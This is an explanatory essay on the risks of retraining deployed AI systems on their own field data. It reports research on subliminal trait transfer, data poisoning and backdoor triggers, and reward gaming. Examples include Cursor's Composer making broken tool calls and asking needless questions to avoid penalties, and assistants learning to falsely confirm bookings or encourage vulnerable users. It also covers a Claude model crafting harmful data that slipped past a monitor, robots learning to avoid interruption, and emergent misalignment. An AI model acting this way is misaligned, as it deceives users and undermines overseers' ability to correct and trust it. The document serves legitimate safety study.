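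Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of feedback in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using records of 130,000 critical-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the resulting treatment worked. To compare models fairly, they fixed sensitivity, the share of patients who would die that each model flagged, at 90%, and measured specificity, the share of other patients it correctly left unflagged.

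A mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. A mortality model also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when developers built it after the hospital had begun using a model for acute kidney injury. When the two models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* uses sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, to explain how an earlier model can affect a later one. Preventing sepsis also prevents some deaths, so a mortality model built later learns from altered patient histories.

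The ranges are wide because the results depend on how clinicians respond, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The study covered only models that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data. It is good evidence that routine retraining can do harm, but the amount of harm at a particular hospital could be quite different from what the study found.

Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting, and suggested that hospitals may have to record when a model influenced care. Developers need that record, but they still have to decide what to do with the affected patients' data. If they exclude everyone whom doctors treated because of an alert, the remaining patients are mostly those the model classified as safe or whose alerts doctors ignored. A model trained on that group would have few examples of the cases that matter most.

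The hospital could get a cleaner comparison from held-out cases that the model cannot influence, for example by withholding alerts from a random 5% of patients and following their outcomes. In the example above, five of every 100 patients with the pattern would then go without alerts, resulting in one additional death. Random withholding is defensible only while nobody knows whether the alerts help. Introducing the model ward by ward provides a temporary comparison without taking alerts away from anyone who already has them. Records from before the model was introduced are also free of its influence, but they become less representative as treatments and patients change.

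### Learning from the incumbent's output

A chatbot's logs and a coding agent's finished tasks consist largely of text that the deployed model wrote, so an organisation that retrains on them is training one model on another's output. Reviewers can find and remove most of the obvious problems, such as bad advice or broken code. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that don't mention it, is harder to spot.

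Cloud and colleagues introduced subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, then train a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, this worked only when the teacher and student began as the same model or behaved very similarly.

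This condition often holds in a learning loop, where developers may build each version by training a fresh copy of the same base model on its predecessor's output. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They gave three copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a preference for owls, and used a filter to pass only numbers and punctuation from each generation to the next. The first models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% after one generation and was still 21.1% after ten, while the unmodified model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The researchers chose two of the three starting models because many of their outputs passed the filter, so the rates may not be typical.

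The effect may be too fragile to matter much. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and it was strongest with medium-sized add-ons. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction given before a conversation. In one set of tests, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the prompt matched the one used in training, but only to 12.9% with no prompt.

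These findings narrow the risk considerably, but many companies use LoRA and often keep the same system prompt in training and deployment. Changing the prompt can also hide a trait without removing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the owl direction on every question.

Screening the content does little to prevent this. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models became more likely to prefer dolphins after training on faithful paraphrases by a teacher model that preferred them. The increase was 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and 18.1 when it contradicted the preference. The paper suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it. This is sensible because a trait is easier to find in the teacher's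 answers than in its lists of numbers.

The source of training data can also affect safety. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports on agents trained on harmless records of tool use. When given an opportunity to leak information, agents trained on records from Google's Gemini did so 15.5% of the time and those trained on records from Anthropic's Claude 11.0%, compared with a baseline of 4.6%. Both models had produced their records from the same instructions and tasks. Rates of blackmail, the other behaviour tested, stayed near zero.

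Technical remedies are at an early stage. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a modified training procedure called liminal training reduced the transfer and kept most of the useful learning. Paraphrasing the data often failed, and freezing layers of the student model helped only partly and made it worse at its task. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that many defences also require developers to know which trait they are looking for.

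### Data that someone planted

When a system learns from field data, anyone who can affect what it observes can contribute to its training. An opponent can put out decoys, a customer can rate bad answers highly, and a stranger can publish code that a coding agent will later read. Data poisoning means deliberately using this access to change what a model learns. One common aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

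Large amounts of clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data rather than dilute it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model that always answered in German produce 5,000 lists of numbers for requests from a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, the student gave German answers to 72% of the test questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

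Their explanation is that the poisoned data alone don't reveal what causes the German. Every example contains both the task, continuing a list, and the name, so training attributes the trait mostly to the task. The clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple regression model gives the share of the trait that the student shows when the trigger is present:

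*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, *L* is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 after adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones. These results are similar to the observed 0% and 72%, but they do not test the theory because the researchers chose the constants for illustration.

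The same pattern appeared in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training on these and some ordinary images of higher digits, the network classified 9.8% of patched higher digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without patches raised that share to 60.5%.

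Something like this could happen to the inspection drone without an attacker. Suppose a contractor supplies photographs with its logo in one corner and carelessly labels many cracked insulators as sound. If the company mixes these with its own photographs, which have accurate labels and no logo, the detector could learn that a logo means a sound insulator. Training a trial model on the contractor's batch alone might not reveal the problem.

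The experiments used small models and poisoned data the researchers made themselves, so the percentages may not carry over to large commercial systems. Even so, reviewers can't always tell whether a batch is safe without considering the data that developers will combine it with.

Automated screening can miss harmful data even when it covers the whole training set. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, an Anthropic study, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write data that would teach a small research model harmful behaviour without alerting a monitor much like the ones that screen Anthropic's own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded. The researchers deliberately gave Claude the advantage, and the monitor is only one of several defences. An outsider would normally have fewer chances to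 practise. There is good reason not to tell unknown contributors why their data failed a check, because that feedback would help them practise.

### Deciding what to admit

Provenance records, which show where each item came from and what happened to it, make most other safeguards possible. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, treats a system's behaviour as the product of a whole configuration, *c* = (*k*, *d*, *f*, *θ*, *p*, *e*). The letters stand for the code, the data snapshot, the definitions of the input features, the model's weights, the prompts and the computing environment. Reproducing an old behaviour requires the exact version of all six. For field data, the organisation also needs to know how the system influenced each item. The electricity company could keep the following with every photograph:

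| What the company records | What the record makes possible |
|---|---|
| Why the drone visited the pylon, and how probable the visit was | Weighting favoured and neglected pylons correctly |
| Which versions of the planner and detector were running | Separating data that different versions shaped |
| Any repair that followed an alert | Finding sound insulators that were cracked before the repair |
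| Who or what assigned the label, and from what evidence | Removing labels that came from the detector itself |
| The supplier, site and camera | Limiting one source's influence, or retraining without it |

Keeping these details takes storage and staff time, and when the records concern patients or customers it creates more personal data to protect. But the company cannot reliably reconstruct the probability of a visit years later. Developers should keep the details in a separate file, because a source tag inside the training examples could itself become a trigger. Clarke and colleagues found that the German answers disappeared in all nine settings where they removed the names. They suggest standardising or removing such source-specific features before mixing data, but have not yet tested this as a general defence.

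The company can also quarantine new data before training on it, while it waits for outcomes, checks a random sample independently, and trains disposable models on the new batch alone and on the batch mixed with existing data. It should test the model trained on the mixture with and without each source's distinctive features, such as the contractor's logo. These tests can still miss a trigger that nobody suspects. Quarantine also delays useful updates, which is a serious problem for armies at war, but they can't safely skip it because their opponents have the strongest motive to plant data.

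Capping how much any one source may contribute limits the damage if the other checks fail, but a percentage cap alone is too weak. In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, the attack worked with about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, and a 1% cap would have allowed about 1,000. They also cite work by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models of very different sizes, regardless of the amount of clean data. The company therefore needs to limit the number of examples from each source as well as their share, and to check that apparently separate sources aren't one person with many accounts. A strict cap can also remove rare but valuable data, such as most of the examples of heavy snow if only one depot works in it.

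Suppose the contractor now offers 6,000 photographs of insulators. The company crops out the logos and places the batch in quarantine. Climbers inspect a random 300 of the insulators, which takes a month at ten a day, and find every label correct. An error rate above 1% is therefore unlikely, but as many as 60 labels in the batch could still be wrong. The company can't tell from the language-model experiments whether 60 wrong labels would harm its detector, so it also trains a trial version on the mixture and tests it on insulators that climbers have examined.

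## Turning field outcomes into a training signal

The crack detector learns from labels, and a climber can check a label by looking at the insulator. Most of what autonomous systems do has no correct label to check against. When a coding agent rewrites a function, nobody knows what the best rewrite would have been, but the agent's developers can see whether the programmer kept it. They turn these observations into a reward, a number that is higher when things went well, and reinforcement learning changes the system so that it gets higher rewards.

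The reward stands in for what the organisation wants, and small choices about it have large effects. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, offers a simple example. Its Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, predicting a programmer's next edit and showing it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, suppose that a suggestion should appear only if the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

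0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. The three numbers therefore express a judgement about how much distraction a useful suggestion is worth. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, but the principle is the same. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer bad ones to ignore.

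Acceptance is still only a proxy. If a programmer accepts code with a security hole, the model still receives a reward of 0.75. This matters little early in training, because the easiest way to get code accepted is to make it useful. As the easy improvements run out, more of the remaining ways to raise the score exploit differences between the reward and the intent. Researchers call this reward hacking or reward gaming.

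### A new coding agent every five hours

Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Cursor records how users respond to the current version, turns billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) from these interactions into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs automated tests, including its own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

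Cursor works at this speed because its training method estimates how to improve a model from that model's own actions, and the estimate gets worse if the data come from an older version. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training Meta's social chatbots on conversations with the latest model raised engagement depth, a measure of how much active users use the product, by 10.6% compared with training on conversations with earlier models.

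Cursor checked the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. All three measures improved, but Jackson and colleagues give no baseline rates or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much difference a programmer would notice.

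Composer also learned to game its reward in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or use the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so these examples never produced a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Training probably encouraged broken calls, even though it never rewarded them, by discouraging everything else. Suppose that on a hard task the model attempts a solution 95% of the time and breaks a call 5% of the time. Most attempts fail and training penalises them, which makes attempts less likely. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so broken calls become more common. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

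The second way was to ask needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it was not penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. With Tab's illustrative numbers, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.05, while a question has a reward of 0. Cursor wants Tab to show nothing in that case, but when someone has asked an agent to change the code, asking a question instead is often a way of avoiding the work.

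Some questions are useful, so Cursor could not penalise them all heavily. But its reward did not discourage Composer from asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised. Jackson and colleagues don't explain the change. In the Tab example, a penalty of 0.1 for each question would make an edit worthwhile whenever its chance of acceptance was above 15%.

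Longer tasks make it harder to aim a reward at the behaviour that needs to change. If an agent makes hundreds of tool calls and one of them names a tool that doesn't exist, that mistake barely affects the final score. Cursor therefore added feedback at the point of the error when training a later model, described in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. It inserted a short hint there, such as a list of the available tools, observed how the hint changed the model's probabilities for its next words, and trained the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

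### Do users expose the gaming?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any step between the user's action and the reward could contain a mistake. But they argue that real users also make it harder for a model to get away with gaming the reward. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas programmers who need working code are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat becomes something like a bug report.

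Simulated training does have this problem. Cursor had Composer 2.5 rebuild features that had been deleted from a codebase. In one case the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party software interface. These shortcuts counted as successes in the score, but automated monitoring caught them.

The argument about users is weaker because it assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is in doubt. Users can expose gaming only if they notice it and dislike it, and Cursor's own evidence is mixed. A programmer whose agent keeps breaking its tool calls will probably complain, but it was monitoring that revealed the excess questions, after a faulty reward based on user reactions had already encouraged them.

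In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, which scores replies, to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would get a heart emoji. Users give a heart to about one reply in 1,000. The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot, giving the heart score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million real prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3.

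People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version. That version sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish, and its score from the separate helpfulness model fell by 16%. The live measure of success showed only an improvement, and the researchers found the problem by examining the responses.

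Before this training, the heart predictor had looked very reliable. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts. A measure can predict satisfaction well until developers optimise for it, so its past accuracy is weak evidence that it will make a good reward. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the scores together, but they have not yet tested this.

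In other cases, users can't see what is wrong. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models on ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, an assistant's ticket-booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to confirm bookings it hadn't made. A real traveller would find out eventually, but perhaps long after rating the conversation. Composer typically gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is too soon to reveal many security flaws.

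The harm can also fall on very few people. In another scenario, users told a chatbot about destructive urges, and only 2% of them gave good ratings when it encouraged those urges. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their descriptions, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) showed no difference from the original model, and an average satisfaction score would not reveal the harm either.

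Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios, but with this filter the booking assistant learned to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder to detect than a false confirmation. All these users were simulated, so the experiments show what training can find if such people exist, but not how many there are. A product with millions of users seems very likely to have some.

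Meta's later work suggests that developers have reason to be cautious about live ratings. Nie and colleagues found that users often ignore an early clarifying question and save their thumbs-up for the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-ups would ask too few questions, the opposite of Composer's fault. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and flattery led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update. Meta's team used these signals only to help rank possible training examples, not directly as rewards, and relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences.

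Replacing user ratings with an automated judge doesn't necessarily stop a system from learning to agree with users. Experiments in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) indicate that reinforcement learning can still amplify agreement if the judge's criteria treat support as validation or the avoidance of conflict. Developers also shouldn't try to remove everything that users like. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of responses with equivalent substance. Participants preferred the response that engaged more receptively with the other person's view, and expected users to be more willing to listen to it. A reward that penalised this receptiveness could make good advice less effective.

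Cursor's claim therefore holds best where users can check the result quickly and their interests match the company's. Programming often meets both conditions, at least for code that visibly fails, but companionship, advice and anything with delayed consequences often don't.

### How far to push an imperfect reward

A reward that works well at first can become harmful if training pushes too far. Measuring this requires some way to express how much a system has changed. Researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. If π₀(*y*) and π(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* before and after training, then

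KL = Σ π(*y*) ln[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)]

Suppose a model used to pick each of two answers half the time and now picks one of them 90% of the time. Its KL divergence from the old version, which would be zero if nothing had changed, is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to study what happens to true quality as training continues. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they had a large "gold" reward model play the part of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then trained a language model to score well with a proxy while they tracked the gold score. The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose and then fell, roughly following

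*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *R* is the gain in gold reward. α represents how much training helps, and β represents how quickly exploiting the proxy erodes that benefit. Setting the slope, α − β − β ln *d*, to zero gives a peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.36 near *d* = 2.7 and falls back to zero near *d* = 7.4. Beyond that, the trained model is worse than the starting model, even though it still scores higher on the proxy.

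The fall in true quality requires proxy errors that get worse as training continues. For example, the model may start producing answers unlike those the proxy learned from, and the proxy may score some of them far too highly. Random error alone would not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, half of any apparent gain is real on average, so true quality still rises, but more slowly than the proxy score does.

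Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though this may depend on the training settings. The curve is a fit to one experimental setup in which a model stood in for people, and it can't be exactly right near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

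*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same overoptimization curve in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, so removing that model doesn't solve the problem. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining several reward models reduces overoptimization.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested what happens when developers repeatedly collect new preferences and retrain the reward model, using small models over four rounds. Over-optimisation generally shrank from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained with every method tested. Training the reward model on the preferences from every round worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting the language model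 from its original version each round was the most reliable approach, though it limited how far training could go. Models that built on the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

More data also helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

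where *M* is the number of preference comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once data are the limit, increasing *M* from 10,000 to a million raises the gain by only about 22%. Allowing more divergence at that point adds no benefit and risks over-optimisation. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, which is very slow.

Companies can look for signs that a live product has passed the peak, even though they can't plot its true curve. Nie and colleagues found such signs in the twelfth version of Meta's social chatbot. A reward model trained on user conversations rated its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual win rate of 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, gave it a win rate of only 43.7%. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Meta now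 treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and keeps win rates below 65%. The next three versions improved engagement again, which supports the limit, but three successes are too few to show that 65% is the right number.

That failure was visible because users talked to the chatbot less. But engagement was also the company's goal, so the test could not have shown whether users were talking to it more than was good for them.

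As with the drone's crack detector, small changes can add up unnoticed unless developers measure them from a fixed reference version. Meta's training penalised distance from a moving average of the initial and later versions, so the reference gradually followed the system. If each release moves *d* by 0.1 in the same direction, the 27th reaches the peak of the illustrative curve, unless fresh feedback moves the peak further away. At one release every five hours, this takes less than six days.

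### What overrides teach

A system can learn the wrong lesson from an override, even though overrides seem unusually good as training data because someone thought the situation was bad enough to step in.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for going outside to fetch one. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it receives nothing. Going outside therefore earns an average of 0.5, if we ignore the extra time a trip takes. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers fetching boxes more important. A more capable system might learn to disable its off switch for the same reason, or to provoke interruptions if they brought more reward than working.

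Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Many systems estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, move this estimate towards different targets:

Q-learning: *r* + γ maxₐ′ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

In both, *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation and γ discounts future rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the system actually takes next, including one a person forces on it. With γ = 1, Sarsa values going outside at 0.5, the average value of fetching a box and being shut down. Q-learning values it at 1, so the Q-learning robot still goes out.

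Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, which means it eventually learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. Sarsa isn't safely interruptible, but a simple change makes it so. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the idea to several agents that learn together.

The proof requires the system to keep trying every action in every situation, and the stop button to fail some of the time early in training. If people always stopped the system in the same place, it would never learn what lies beyond it. The chance that the button works rises towards 100% as training goes on. These conditions might be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a robot near people. Developers also can't assume that Q-learning's immunity applies to Cursor's method, because it learns from the actions the model took, as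 Sarsa does.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding every interrupted episode can introduce its own bias. Suppose a robotaxi attempts a difficult left turn 100 times, and a safety driver takes over just before a collision in ten of them. If those ten attempts are discarded, the remaining records show a perfect success rate. Cursor made a similar mistake when it discarded broken tool calls.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is already correct and that interruptions have nothing to do with the task. Many real overrides do concern the task, and the system ought to learn from them. Developers therefore need to know why the person stepped in:

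| Reason for the override | How to use it in training |
|---|---|
| The system's action was wrong | Mark the action as bad and add the correction as a better example |
| Something outside the task intervened, such as a closed depot | Keep the record, but don't count the lost reward against the system |
| The person misread the situation | Have a second reviewer check it before it affects the reward |
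| Nobody knows what would have happened | Replay the scene in a simulator, or leave it unscored and count how many such cases there are |

Someone other than the developers should check a sample of the reasons given for overrides, because classifying overrides that reflect badly on the system as outside interference would make it look better than it is. An absence of overrides may mean that the system did well or that the person had stopped paying attention.

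### Changing the users instead of serving them

A system that learns from people's reactions can also raise its score by changing those people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable, either by narrowing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Although the incentive to change users exists, a recommender trained only on the next click may never learn to do so, because the benefit comes later.

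Krueger and colleagues built a simple game to test when such an incentive stops being hidden. In each round, an agent can give up half a point to gain a full point in the next round. An agent trained only on the current round should never do this, and a basic agent did not. They then trained many agents in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. Agents that had made the sacrifice earlier had higher scores, so the behaviour often spread, although the reward for each round had not changed.

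In a simulated news service, the same selection method made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also shifted faster and further. The researchers tried rotating agents among separate copies of the environment so that no agent would benefit from changes it had made. This worked well in the simple game but failed in the news simulation.

The news simulation is a toy model in which articles change readers' interests by design, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a real product. But a company that trains several versions of a system and keeps the one with the best results after a week is running a similar selection process by hand. Even if each version learns only from immediate reactions, this choice can favour one that has changed its users.

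Driving users away is the easier of the two effects to check for. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) includes comments from people who noticed a chatbot's flattery and stopped using it for anything except practical tasks. This gives some support to Cursor's view that users are hard to fool, but people who leave also stop giving ratings. If 60 of 100 users like flattery and 40 don't, approval is 60%. If 30 of the 40 then leave, approval rises to 86% although nobody has changed their mind.

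Meta's engagement depth measure counts only people who used the chatbot at least once during the test, so a version that drove away occasional users could raise it. Its other main measure, engagement breadth, averages over everyone in the test group, including people who stopped using the chatbot, and would fall if many left. Companies should also calculate approval over everyone in the test group, and count people who give no feedback separately from those who are satisfied.

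This doesn't detect changes in the people who stay. To find such changes, a company could ask a random sample of users what they want from the product before they receive a new version, ask them again some weeks later, and compare their answers with those of users who kept the old one. A company that releases every five hours can't wait that long each time, but it could keep a small group on the reference version and repeat the survey every few months.

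## Updating the system without losing earlier safeguards

Even a good reward covers only the behaviour that someone thought to score. If a coding agent's new training examples contain no deletions, they neither reward nor penalise asking before it deletes a user's files. The agent may still stop asking, because retraining changes weights that it uses both to ask and to finish tasks. The drone's steering and crack detection could share weights in the same way.

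### Forgetting what the training left out

Researchers described catastrophic forgetting as early as 1989. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce error on the current examples. If those examples don't exercise an old skill, nothing stops training from changing the weights in ways that break it.

How much a model forgets depends partly on how developers train it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed example answers, with reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. They then tested unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge or, for the robot, opening and closing drawers. At the same level of performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left the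 old abilities almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

They argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it can only strengthen answers the model already gives some of the time, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever answers someone else wrote. The researchers tested this on a small network that had to tell even digits from odd ones and could answer with any even digit when shown an even one. The KL divergence between the old and new networks, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. The network forgot least of all when supervised fine-tuning used the correct labels closest to its existing outputs, so distance from the original model seems to matter more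 than the training method.

Developers can measure the KL divergence between the old and updated models without listing everything a large model can do, but it is only a rough guide to forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its own models and tasks, so a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variation. A large divergence is a useful warning sign, but developers still need to test the old abilities when the divergence is small.

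### Losing safety training

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests late in its training, and later training can undo this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chatbots on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests with helpful answers. After one pass through the data, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 31.8% of harmful requests, up from 5.5%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Nobody had attacked these models, and the training data contained no harmful examples for a filter to remove.

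In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant's answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't requested and the assistant didn't mention. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not do this. In the original tests, neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it for teaching purposes, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters as well as the code itself.

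Other training data can have a similar effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The cause is still disputed. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reviews several explanations, including that the model partly forgets its safety training and that learning to behave badly in general takes a smaller change to the weights than learning to behave badly in only one area.

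Susceptibility varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate *r*₀ before training and *r*₁ afterwards, their score is

Δ = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (1 − *r*₀)

so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, half of the worsening that was possible. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. The researchers trained each combination only once, and Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points of general capability, which may explain part of its score.

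They also found that the usual test, eight open-ended questions from the original work, can miss damage. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on it, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Models trained on wrong mathematics also scored zero, although their deception score had risen by 0.31. A company that retrains its coding agent and runs only a short general safety test could easily miss changes like these.

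### Agents that change while their weights stay fixed

An agent that stores lessons from its work can lose safeguards without any training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement that leads to unintended harm "misevolution". They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and save strategies from them, then asked it for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

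In a second experiment, a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and stored the experience. By round 60 its safety had collapsed because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The researchers used only ten test queries at each checkpoint, so the exact timing is uncertain, but the experiment is a clear example of how a single memory can change an agent's behaviour.

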